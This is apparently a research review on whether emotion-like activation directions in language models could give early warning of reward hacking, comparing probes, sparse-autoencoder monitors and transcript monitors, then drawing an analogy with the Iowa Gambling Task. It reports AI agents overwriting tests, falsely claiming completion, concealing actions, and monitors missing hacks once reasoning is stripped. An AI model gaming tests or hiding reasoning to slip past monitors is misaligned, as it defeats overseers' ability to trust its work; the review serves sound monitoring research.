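Anthropic's comparison of turns before destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview meets the first two of these better than most work on emotion vectors.

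### When reading the situation is enough

These experiments differ from the original proposal in several ways. The three models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters and are probably much smaller than Claude. Only the Gemma case involved emotion vectors, and it concerned blackmail rather than reward hacking. An agent in a blackmail scenario reads some emails and makes a choice, whereas an agent on an impossible coding task may fail dozens of times before choosing whether to hack. Its runs therefore have more time to diverge, and an emotional signal has more time to distinguish the runs that will end in a hack. Prefills are also artificial because the model continues a course of action it didn't start.

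The best defence of emotion vectors is that even if they reflect only the model's situation, the situation can predict what the model will do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve a hopeless task, and that 20 of those end in a hack, compared with 5 of the other 900. An alarm triggered only by hopeless tasks would catch 20 of the 25 hacks, and a fifth of its alarms would be correct, compared with one in forty if runs were picked at random. The students' sorting experiment at Harvard is an extreme case, because no model cheated when the time limit was feasible. An operator could review all 100 runs with a hopeless task, or withdraw the task.

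This is a reason to read activations only if an operator could not recognise the situation as well without them. Gao's results on two tasks are encouraging. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, a text monitor caught 38% of high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64%. Activations also raised the share of refusals predicted from 61% to 72%, even though the text monitor for that task included forecasts from a larger model. They added nothing to predictions of whether an agent would obey instructions planted in its tool results, which is the closest of these tasks to predicting a harmful action.

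A monitor that tracks the situation can also flag a harmless one as dangerous. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Emotion vectors may also miss what matters in a situation. Peiris proposes checking them in the episodes where Claude Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in those episodes, but it did not report emotion readings. If the emotion vectors are flat there, a monitor built on them would miss some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector rises on failing tasks. If so, those features would give an earlier warning.

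Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found that even with a signal built to detect reward hacking, a high score did not necessarily mean that an exploit was imminent, partly because the agent also needs something in its environment to exploit.

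## Monitors trained on reward hacking itself

An emotion vector is worth monitoring only if it catches hacks that other monitors miss, or catches them sooner. Some researchers have trained monitors on examples of reward hacking, and others have given the transcript to another language model. The best monitors of each kind catch more than 80% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5% or less. But these figures measure detection in finished answers and runs, so they don't show how much warning the monitors could give.

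### Sparse features and a classifier for each layer

Wilhelm and colleagues built their monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3. They fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and a hack version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a scoring rule, for example by stuffing a text with the keywords a grader looks for. They also trained versions on mixed data, in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks.

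Their monitor first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Anthropic used to examine Claude Mythos Preview. It learns to rewrite the list of activations h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the directions and f₁ to fₙ measure how strongly each is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero while keeping the sum close to h, so a few active features describe each token. Wilhelm and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 8,000 features for each of the last four layers.

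Each layer then has its own linear classifier. After rescaling the features and compressing them to their main directions of variation, the classifier computes a probability of hacking for token t at layer ℓ:

p(t, ℓ) = σ(w · x + b)

In this formula, x is the compressed list of features, w and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The monitor averages these probabilities over all the tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, and then over the four layers. It flags the answer if the final average is at least 0.5.

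To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-4o classify each answer as a hack or not. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and sensitivity s as 2Ps / (P + s). It equals 1 when the monitor flags exactly the answers that GPT-4o classified as hacks. The table gives the scores for answers without written reasoning.

| Share of hacks in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
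| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The main strength of these results is that the monitor learned only from the control and hack versions, so the mixed versions were new to it. But the scores are harder to interpret than they look. If a share q of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 2q / (1 + q), which is 0.89 when 80% of answers are hacks. The perfect scores for the control versions are also odd, because a model trained on ordinary instructions should produce few hacks for a monitor to find. For both Falcon and Qwen, the scores at 10% and 90% are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

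The labels are a bigger problem, because every token from the hack version counted as a positive example, even in an honest answer. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish the activations of two fine-tuned models, and it could have learned little more than the constant shift caused by fine-tuning, like the Qwen direction with an AUC of 1.000 that never raised an alarm. The comparison with GPT-4o partly guards against this because it is answer by answer, but if a version hacks nearly every time, the classifier can score well just by recognising the version. A better test would check whether a single mixed version's hacking answers score higher than its honest ones.

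### Early in Llama, late in Qwen

The same study tracked the score through written reasoning of about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, averaging it in blocks of 64. In Llama, the score started high and gradually fell. In Qwen, it rose sharply towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late in versions trained on 5% or 10% hacks and was more even in versions trained on higher percentages. These patterns held at every length of reasoning.

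An early signal like Llama's would be far more useful to an operator than a late one like Qwen's, but the monitor's final decision uses the average score, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.2 over the reasoning in one run and rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 in another. Both runs average 0.55, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the monitor flags both. A live version that kept a running average would flag the first run immediately. It would flag the second only after 86% of the reasoning, although the score for the current token would have passed 0.5 at 43%.

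Even Llama's early signal is only partial evidence of early detection. The time axis covers the reasoning from start to end but doesn't mark where a hack begins. The high score at the start could also reflect which version of the model was running, because each curve averages all of that version's answers, including the honest ones.

Written reasoning also raised the score, compared with direct answers, in versions trained on 5% or 10% hacks, mostly in Llama and Falcon. The control versions' scores stayed low. An operator who set an alert threshold using direct answers might therefore get more alerts once the model writes out its reasoning.

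### From single answers to agents

Wilhelm and Kao reused the monitor on agents that write reasoning before each action, in two simulated environments. One was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easier grader or falsely claiming that the task was complete. The other was WebShop, an imitation online shop, where the risk was a poor purchase. The monitor had to use information from one step to predict whether the agent would do something bad at the next, so this is a much more direct test of early warning.

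Because an agent can cheat only where there is something to exploit, they added context to the activation score: the agent's position in the run, its previous action, how much reasoning it was allowed, and whether a cheating action was available. They also added entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v the model could write next. H is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy could help distinguish steps where the agent is undecided from steps where it has settled on an action.

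The results for Qwen depend on what the monitor has to predict. For bad actions in general, a category that includes invalid moves and made up 53% of steps, the activation score did no better than chance. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk caught 19.7% of the bad actions. Flagging the same share of steps using entropy alone caught 25.7%, and using all the features together caught 30.6%.

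For explicit cheating, which made up only 2.5% of steps, the activation score did much better. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores caught 67.9% of the exploits, and adding entropy and context lowered this to 60.3%. Adding entropy alone improved average precision across thresholds from 0.134 to 0.156, compared with 0.025 for guessing. The evidence for adding context and entropy is therefore convincing for clumsy behaviour but fairly weak for reward hacking itself. Precision was also poor, with only about one in twelve of the activation score's alarms at the 20% setting preceding an exploit.

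These figures also warrant caution because they pool five versions of Qwen that cheated at very different rates. The version trained on 50% hacks chose the easy grader on 22.5% of its steps, compared with 1.0% for the version trained only on hacks. At those rates, the 50% version accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 184 exploits. Flagging every step from that version and no others would have flagged 8% of all steps and caught more exploits than the activation score did by flagging 20%. Within that version, the activation score alone still predicted the next exploit with an AUC of 0.834 at one setting for the length of reasoning, but this was the best of several settings and included only 39 exploits.

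A high average score poorly predicted which models would cheat. Falcon's hack version averaged 0.999 and never took an exploit action, while its control version averaged 0.075 and occasionally did. Wilhelm and Kao also checked whether the score rose just before risky actions. In some settings it differed between risky and harmless runs, but the direction varied, and they reject the claim that the score always rises first. If even a signal trained on reward hacking doesn't reliably rise beforehand, a few cases of an emotion vector doing so are not enough to show that it can warn of reward hacking.

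In WebShop, activations and entropy together predicted an imminent purchase of any kind better than they predicted a bad one. The AUCs were 0.790 for any purchase and 0.649 for a bad one with Llama, and 0.648 and 0.596 with Qwen. Each AUC is based on only 12 to 60 positive cases, but we would expect this gap if part of the signal reflects an approaching action of any kind.

### Labels for what the agent did

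*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems over at most three turns. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the runs individually by whether the final files contained a shortcut, which avoids the problem of labelling whole models. The AUC compares runs on the same problem and then averages over problems, so a monitor gains nothing by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on. This is a much fairer test than comparing two models.

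Their monitor scores every token the agent writes and averages the eight highest scores. On new problems it reached an AUC of 0.987. Simple features of the finished files, such as signs of edited tests or hard-coded answers, did almost as well, with 0.985. A combination of activations and file features reached 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It took about 8 milliseconds per run.

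Activations therefore added little once the code was complete, and their main advantage is that a monitor can read them sooner. Jiang and colleagues replayed stored runs and cut the last turn short. The AUC was 0.949 with three-quarters of the turn written. On problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests, it was 0.716 with a quarter written. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish detection before the act, because the cuts depend on the length of the turn, not where the shortcut begins. If a turn opens by deleting a test, a monitor that reads the first three-quarters would flag the deletion long after it was written.

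They also found that the choice of label can reverse a detector's ranking. Most detectors trained only on shortcuts that fooled the tests scored unsuccessful attempts lower than honest work, with AUCs as low as 0.133 on problems with editable tests. An agent that deletes one failing test and still fails another has tried to cheat, and an operator would presumably want to know. Anyone testing an emotion vector will also have to decide whether to count failed hacks. That decision may matter more there, because an agent is still stuck after a failed hack but not after a successful one.

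The prompts permitted these shortcuts, in one case telling the agent to make the tests pass by any means. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut. Permission removes much of the conflict between cheating and following instructions, so the activations may differ from those of an agent that cheats against instructions. The detectors still worked on runs without the permissive wording, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00.

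### Directions for shortcuts and deception

The closest rival to an emotion vector is a concept direction built from ordinary sentences. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, made three, for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. For each concept they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. In one shortcut pair, a worker whose employer counts closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over N = 60 of the pairs:

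d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ comes from the sentence with the concept and h⁻ from its partner. All three directions sorted the remaining 20 pairs correctly.

They then used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests. As hacking became more common during training, the average shortcut score rose. The score stayed flat when the models trained without access to the tests, so the rise wasn't a side effect of training itself. The shortcut direction separated hacking attempts from the rest with an AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style.

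The other two concepts, deception and evaluation awareness, did worse. Deception scores rose modestly, but the scores for hacking and honest attempts overlapped a good deal. Evaluation awareness rose somewhat in Phi and hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism, not as a plan to mislead someone.

This weakens the case for using emotion vectors. Like the "desperate" vector, the shortcut direction was built without examples of hacked code, and the sentences used to build it describe the behaviour an operator cares about. It also passed a test against unrelated directions, although verbosity and code style are weaker comparisons than the cats and weather used for Gemma's emotion vectors. But the AUC of 0.970 measures how well the direction separates hacking attempts from others, and no reading was taken at a fixed point before the model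 started to overwrite the tests. Since hacks were concentrated late in training, some of the separation may come from differences between earlier and later versions of the model.

The same experiment suggests that repeated failure pushed the models towards cheating over many rounds of training, somewhat as it does within a single run. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests and did it badly, went back to honest solutions, and then returned to hacking with a method that worked. Whether they returned to hacking depended on how often their honest solutions succeeded. On easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back. The study did not measure whether any emotion vector rose during training.

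Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score as a penalty during training. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to satisfy it without solving the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) treats this outcome as hacking the monitor.

### Predicting the outcome from half the reasoning

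The clearest evidence that activations can predict an outcome before the model has finished reasoning comes from work on harmful requests. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models requests that a safe model should refuse. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately, to see what it would have done at that point. They then tested whether a linear probe on the activations could predict if the answer would be safe.

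Once one 7-billion-parameter model had finished reasoning, the probe had an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text and 0.27 for guessing. The probe also beat graduate students in a smaller test, where those who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't. The reasoning often misled readers, since a model might note that a request was illegal and then comply. On two other models, however, text classifiers matched or beat the probe on a measure that covers every threshold.

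To test for early warning, the researchers applied the probe to the first part of the reasoning and compared its prediction with the final answer. F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end, and they estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. The starting value is well above guessing, so much of the prediction must come from the request itself. The later rise is more interesting because it comes from what the model does with the request.

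Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, followed a probe's score token by token in seven reasoning models. Readings from single tokens were close to useless as a running signal. They jumped by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, between one token and the next, and predicted harmful answers with an average AUC of only 0.72. Keeping the strongest activation seen so far raised this to 0.925. If z(i) is one of the probe's internal values at token i, the running version is:

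m(t) = max of z(1), z(2), …, z(t)

This uses no later tokens, so an operator could compute it live. A plain average over the tokens did nearly as well, at 0.913. Both results support measuring an emotion vector over a stretch of text, and make a spike at one token seem even less reliable as a warning.

Predictions of harmful answers improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but predictions of wrong answers in mathematics were close to their best after the first 5% of it, possibly because the probe detects a hard problem as soon as the model starts on it. Reward hacking could follow either pattern. A probe that detects impossible tasks would give an early signal about the task, while a signal that grows as the model weighs its options might show whether that particular run will end in hacking.

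Chrabąszcz and colleagues also examined samples in which the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, where monitoring activations would matter most. These made up 3% to 12% of samples. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probes caught roughly 40% of them. This is useful because someone reading the reasoning would tend to miss these cases, but it is well below the figures for ordinary cases. Cheating may be similarly hard to detect when the model's writing sounds calm.

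### Monitors that read the transcript

A language model that reads only the transcript, without access to activations, is a strong baseline. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 to test such monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks, including 103 in which a model hacked without being prompted to. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUC of up to 0.96 for reward hacking. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which METR considers about the most its staff could review, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases.

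These monitors read the transcript of a finished run in pieces, each with the opening messages repeated for context. A hack visible in the last piece counts as much as one announced in the first. The results therefore don't show how well the same monitor would do with half a run.

The monitors also missed some blatant cases. In one, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, and a monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a cheating score of zero. METR found its examples partly through suspicious scores and keyword searches, so the dataset may lack the subtlest hacks, which would make every monitor look better than it is.

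Results from a newer dataset are less encouraging for monitoring agents that reveal little of their reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 3,632 runs that exploit flaws in 331 environments, along with 2,352 legitimate runs for comparison. With the agent's full reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, much as in MALT. It caught 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and 44% when they removed all the agent's commentary and left only its actions and their results. The AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, which understates the drop in the share of hacks caught.

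METR had found that hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, but it had few hacks with visible reasoning to compare, so the larger dataset is probably more reliable. In that dataset, the hacks that are hardest to recognise once the reasoning no longer mentions them are simplified algorithms and loopholes in the task's constraints, which look most like legitimate work. Claude's shortcut for summing lists was a hack of this kind.

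Probes can match a strong language model that reads text at detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained linear probes for 18 signs of misaligned thinking, and reports that they matched such a model across five behaviours, with an AUC of 0.935 on new benchmarks. Developers who want an activation monitor that takes little compute therefore already have options that don't use emotion-like signals.

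### What an emotion vector could still add

An emotion vector has the best chance of helping with hacks that are missing from the training data. When Jiang and colleagues left whole types of shortcut out of training, their detectors still found unfamiliar tricks in the solution file with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC for test tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, the version they had selected as best fell to 0.634, although another version still reached 0.917. An emotion vector might lose less performance in a new environment, but the shortcut direction might too.

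Emotion vectors might also help with agents that write little about their plans, since text monitors miss so many of those agents' hacks. But *Terminal Wrench* created its silent runs by deleting text after the agent had already written and read its own reasoning. If an agent never wrote such reasoning, an emotion vector would also have less emotional text to respond to, so it might be weakened by the lack of text just as the text monitor is.

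Measuring the added value would be straightforward. A researcher could fit one predictor on a hacking score and a second that also includes the "desperate" reading:

log-odds of a hack = a + b × (hacking score) + c × ("desperate" reading)

The emotion vector is worth adding if the second predictor, using only readings from before the hack, catches more hacks on new runs than the first at the same false-positive rate. The comparison should also include a text monitor and a count of failed tests. None of the trained monitors described here used an emotion vector as an input.

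The runs that Jiang and colleagues released would be a convenient place to start, because Qwen3-8B is an open model and anyone can recompute its activations from the transcripts. But three turns leave little time for failures to accumulate, and the prompts already permitted cheating. Desperation would be more likely to appear, and to affect the model's behavior, in long runs on impossible tasks with instructions not to cheat.

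## The Iowa Gambling Task and what sweating before a bad choice means

Psychologists have measured emotional signals before bad choices since the 1990s, mostly with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa devised it to study patients who reasoned well in the laboratory but made disastrous decisions in life. They reported that healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a losing deck, even before they could say which decks were losing. If so, sweating would give a warning that the player couldn't yet put into words. Other researchers have often found the same sweating but disagree about what causes it.

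### Four decks and 100 cards

Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over cards one at a time from four decks that look identical. They are told to win as much as possible and that some decks are worse than others. They don't know which decks are worse, or that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins a fixed sum, and some cards also carry a penalty. The table uses the card-by-card payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* The last column is the standard deviation of a single card's net result, which measures how widely results vary around their average.

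| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards | Standard deviation per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 | $135 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 | $375 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 | $25 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 | $75 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money overall. Their results also vary about five times as widely as those of the winning decks with the same number of penalties, C and D respectively. A signal that rises before someone draws from A or B could therefore reflect either the expected loss or the size of the variation.

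The losing decks also look better at the start. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and the $1,250 penalty comes on the ninth. On deck A, the penalties don't exceed the winnings until the tenth card. A player who favours A and B at first is responding sensibly to the results so far.

### Sweating before a losing deck

To measure skin conductance, researchers apply a small constant voltage between two points on the skin. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, so the reading rises with arousal. The response takes a few seconds to appear and longer to fade, so the Iowa researchers left a long pause between cards, typically more than 15 seconds, according to *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006). The Iowa researchers counted a response as anticipatory if it came in the five seconds before the player chose a card.

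In 1996, Bechara and colleagues tested 12 healthy people and seven patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Both groups showed skin conductance responses after wins and losses. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to show them before choosing, and more strongly before the losing decks, A and B, than before C and D. The patients never developed this earlier response, and they kept choosing from A and B.

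A second experiment, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), tested whether the response came before players knew how the game worked. Bechara and colleagues interrupted ten healthy players and six patients after the first 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked them to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. They used the answers to divide each healthy player's game into periods. On average, a "pre-hunch" period with no understanding began at about card 10, shortly after the first penalties. Players had a hunch about the decks from about card 50 and a clear idea of them from about card 80.

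Bechara and colleagues report that the anticipatory sweating and the preference for good decks both began in the pre-hunch period. About three of the ten healthy players never clearly understood the game, yet they sweated before choosing from bad decks and chose well overall. Three of the six patients did understand it, but they neither sweated beforehand nor chose well.

The pattern is striking, but it comes from 16 people. The difference in sweating before players had a hunch matters most for early warning, but it was not statistically significant.

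### Damasio's alarm bell

Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis before the Iowa Gambling Task existed. He based it on patients such as EVR, who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex after a brain tumour. EVR scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, but he could no longer plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. In later tests, patients like him responded abnormally to emotional material. Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion had damaged their decisions.

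On Damasio's account, when a person considers an option, they partly re-enter the bodily state that similar options led to in the past. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, quote his description of a negative marker as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as "a beacon of incentive". The markers quickly rule out some options, so that slower reasoning has fewer to compare. They can work whether or not the person notices them. They don't always involve the body, because the brain can simulate the bodily reaction through what Damasio calls an "as-if" loop.

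Damasio applied this to the card game. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* quotes him as writing that healthy players' brains "were signaling the relative badness of the particular deck before the actual card-turning".

Damasio's theory is a claim about what causes good decisions, but sweating could reliably predict bad choices without influencing them, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. If sweating were shown to have no effect on choice, that would count against the theory, but sweating could still serve as a warning. Evidence that people sweat just as much before good choices would count against both the theory and the use of sweating as a warning.

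Researchers classify each sweat response by the deck the player goes on to choose, so a response recorded before a bad deck is one that failed to put the player off. If a player considers deck B, sweats, and takes a card from deck D instead, the response counts towards the good decks. Dunn and colleagues note that players can shift their attention between all four decks before settling on one. The recorded difference between good and bad decks may therefore understate how strongly people react to a bad deck while they consider it.

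### What players know, and when

The Iowa researchers' open questions may have missed much of what players knew. People often leave out knowledge they consider tentative, and some are simply more talkative than others. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, at the same points in the game. The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck, to estimate its average result, and to name the one deck they would choose if they had to stay with it. It also asked how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From these answers, the researchers could calculate the result that a player ought to expect:

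expected result = win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

For deck B, correct answers give 100 − (1/10) × 1,250, or −$25 per card.

Maia and McClelland sorted knowledge into three levels. At level 0, a player has no conscious preference for a good deck. At level 1, the player prefers one but can't give a reason based on its results, and at level 2 the player can. In every round of questions, most players knew the best decks by every measure. Players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Only two players ever chose well and stated the right preference without such figures on either measure. One of them chose at random for most of the game, and the other explained her preference in words.

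The students who answered the original questions reproduced the original pattern, which suggests that the questions caused the difference in results. The detailed questionnaire could have taught players about the game, but the two groups chose about equally well. With 20 players in each group, though, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Maia and McClelland's results can be explained without an unconscious influence, and they suggest that players might sweat because of what they already know. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the results don't rule out such an influence, since players who can report a good strategy may still be acting on something else.

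Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about emotion, and that it didn't matter whether players were conscious of the facts. Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat in many ways, since the Iowa group had earlier stressed that unconscious signals come before conscious knowledge. The reply protects the theory, but if players can already say which decks are bad, an observer could ask them and wouldn't need the electrodes. Similarly, an operator has little need for a probe that does no better than a text monitor.

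The two sides also disagreed about timing. Bechara and colleagues argued that the sweating began when players had at most a hunch, too early for knowledge to have caused it. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that their own players already knew a good deal when first questioned, at card 20. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they defined the best decks as those with the best results for that player so far, and at card 20 those could easily be A and B, which lose in the end. Dunn and colleagues cite the early knowledge against the Iowa group without mentioning this definition, although they also report an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which players' ratings of the decks were more accurate than chance after 20 cards.

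Maia and McClelland therefore checked when their players knew that C and D were the good decks. By card 50, at least 80% of them knew this on every measure. The hunch period in the 1997 experiment also began around card 50, and there was no significant difference in sweating before then. So the evidence doesn't establish that either the sweating or the knowledge came first. The figures for sweating and knowledge also come from different people, because Maia and McClelland didn't measure skin conductance. Later experiments recorded both in the same players, but Xu and Huang (2020), in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, describe the results of those experiments as inconsistent.

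### Patients who know and still choose badly

The Iowa group's best argument rests on the patients. Bechara and colleagues asked why patients who knew a deck was bad didn't sweat, if that knowledge is what makes people sweat. Maia and McClelland suggest that the knowledge could make healthy players sweat, while the patients' injury could keep it from triggering sweat or guiding their choices. Both this explanation and Damasio's theory fit the results.

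The two accounts differ more clearly on why the patients choose badly. The Iowa group had described them as blind to future consequences. Maia and McClelland object that a card's penalty comes immediately, so even someone who cared only about the next card should avoid decks A and B. They think the patients struggle to drop a preference for a deck once it stops being profitable. The order of the cards leads everyone to prefer the losing decks at first, and healthy players later switch.

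Fellows and Farah tested this idea by reordering the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked better at the start. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex then did about as well as healthy players. If the patients had needed bodily markers to tell good decks from bad, they should have failed this version too.

Bechara and colleagues replied that dropping an old preference takes a "stop" signal, which they consider a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland point to a more direct route through the connections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections causes the same trouble adapting when rewards change. The missing sweat could then be a separate symptom of the same injury, since these injuries usually span several small brain areas. The shuffled game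 makes this explanation more convincing, although Maia and McClelland accept that the evidence doesn't prove Damasio wrong.

The cause would make little difference to an observer who used sweating as an alarm. The patients chose the losing decks most often but did not sweat in anticipation, so the alarm would have missed the people who most needed it.

### When the good decks have the larger swings

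In 2002, Tomb and colleagues separated the size of a deck's wins and penalties from whether it lost money overall. People played the original game and a version in which the good decks had the larger wins and penalties. They chose mostly from the good decks in both. They sweated more before choosing from the bad decks in the original game, as in the Iowa experiments, but more before choosing from the good decks in the altered one.

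The players' sweating had depended on the size of the stakes and not on which deck was better in the long run. It also didn't deter them, since they kept choosing the decks that made them sweat most.

Dunn and colleagues describe two replies from the Iowa group. Somatic markers can be positive as well as negative, so the response in the altered game might have been a positive signal that attracted players to the good decks. Or it might still have been an unconscious warning of a large penalty, which the players overruled because they knew the deck paid off overall.

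Either reply could be right, but under both, people may sweat more before a good choice than before a bad one. If the response can mean either "avoid" or "choose", skin conductance alone can't guide anyone, and some other bodily signal has to distinguish the two. Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not produced evidence of such a signal. Research on emotion gives little reason to expect sweat to make the distinction, since Dunn and colleagues describe it as a poor way to tell positive feelings from negative ones. Under the second reply, the response is a sign of risk, which is close to what Tomb and colleagues had proposed.

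Their experiment doesn't fully separate the swings from the long-run result, because each version of the game ties the two together, in opposite directions. A game with four kinds of deck (good and bad, each with large and small swings) would separate them properly. The original game already allows a rough version of this test. Decks A and B lose the same amount on average, but results on B swing nearly three times as widely. If players sweat because of the swings, they should sweat more before B than before A. Researchers usually pool A with B, which discards the comparison. The test is only rough because the two decks also differ in how often a penalty comes.

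### Healthy players with play money and real money

In *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making*, Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues tested whether sweating separates good players from poor ones. They gave the original game, with all sums divided by 100, to 41 healthy people aged 18 to 28. About half saw their wins and losses only as figures on a screen. For the others, the researchers also handed out and took back real pounds, though nobody could keep them. They measured sweating as the average skin conductance during a five-second countdown before each choice, minus a resting level.

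Skin conductance was slightly higher before the bad decks, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It appeared with play money (p = 0.004) but not with real money (p = 0.97). The researchers had no explanation for this. Heart rate showed no effects.

The difference in sweating before good and bad decks was no larger in good players than in poor ones, and this result bears most on whether sweating acts as a warning. By the Iowa group's own criterion, 25 of the 41 players performed as badly as patients. If sweating before bad decks kept people away from them, these 25 should have sweated less, and there was no sign that they did. Skin conductance was also higher after wins from the bad decks, again only with play money. That fits a response to the size of the payoff better than a warning, which shouldn't follow a win of £1.

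Jenkinson and colleagues conclude that sweating may reflect the size of gains and losses, as Tomb and colleagues had argued. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the bad decks had the larger payoffs throughout. Some of the sweating measured before each choice was also probably a reaction to the previous card. A new card came about every eight seconds, and the countdown began two seconds after the previous result appeared, but skin responses typically start one to four seconds after their cause. A player who took several cards in a row from deck A would then seem to anticipate its penalties while still reacting to earlier ones.

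### Whether the response shapes the choice

Dunn and colleagues review other results that the Iowa group's account doesn't easily explain. Crone and colleagues gave a modified game to 96 students and split them into thirds by performance. Only the best third sweated more before bad decks, but the middle third also learned to avoid those decks, so people can evidently learn the game without the signal. Suzuki and colleagues did find stronger sweat responses before risky decks in 40 Japanese students. But these responses didn't grow with experience, as a learned marker should, and weren't related to how often a student chose those decks. Students who responded more strongly after seeing the result did learn more. In Crone's study, by contrast, performance was related to responses before the choice but not after it.

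The skin response may even come after the decision. In a simpler game for rhesus monkeys, Amiez and colleagues found that skin responses accompanied the wait for a reward after the animal had chosen. People could also decide a few seconds before reaching for a card, then sweat about the result. Skin conductance changes too slowly to distinguish this easily from sweating that helps them decide. An observer would still get a few seconds' notice before the player reached for the card, but the player would already have decided.

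To find out whether the body matters, researchers have tested people whose brains receive less information from it. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the body producing these automatic responses, played better than healthy people. Patients with damage high in the spinal cord played normally. Both results seem to count against Damasio's theory, but its defenders can point to other bodily signals that remained intact, or to the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues comment that having so many ways to explain contrary results makes the theory very hard to disprove.

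They also question the basic comparison between decks. Healthy players take few cards from the bad decks, and most of those come early in the game, when everything is new and people sweat more anyway. Some of the difference in sweating between decks could therefore come from when the cards were drawn. A fair test would compare good and bad choices at the same stage of the game, and none of the standard analyses does this.

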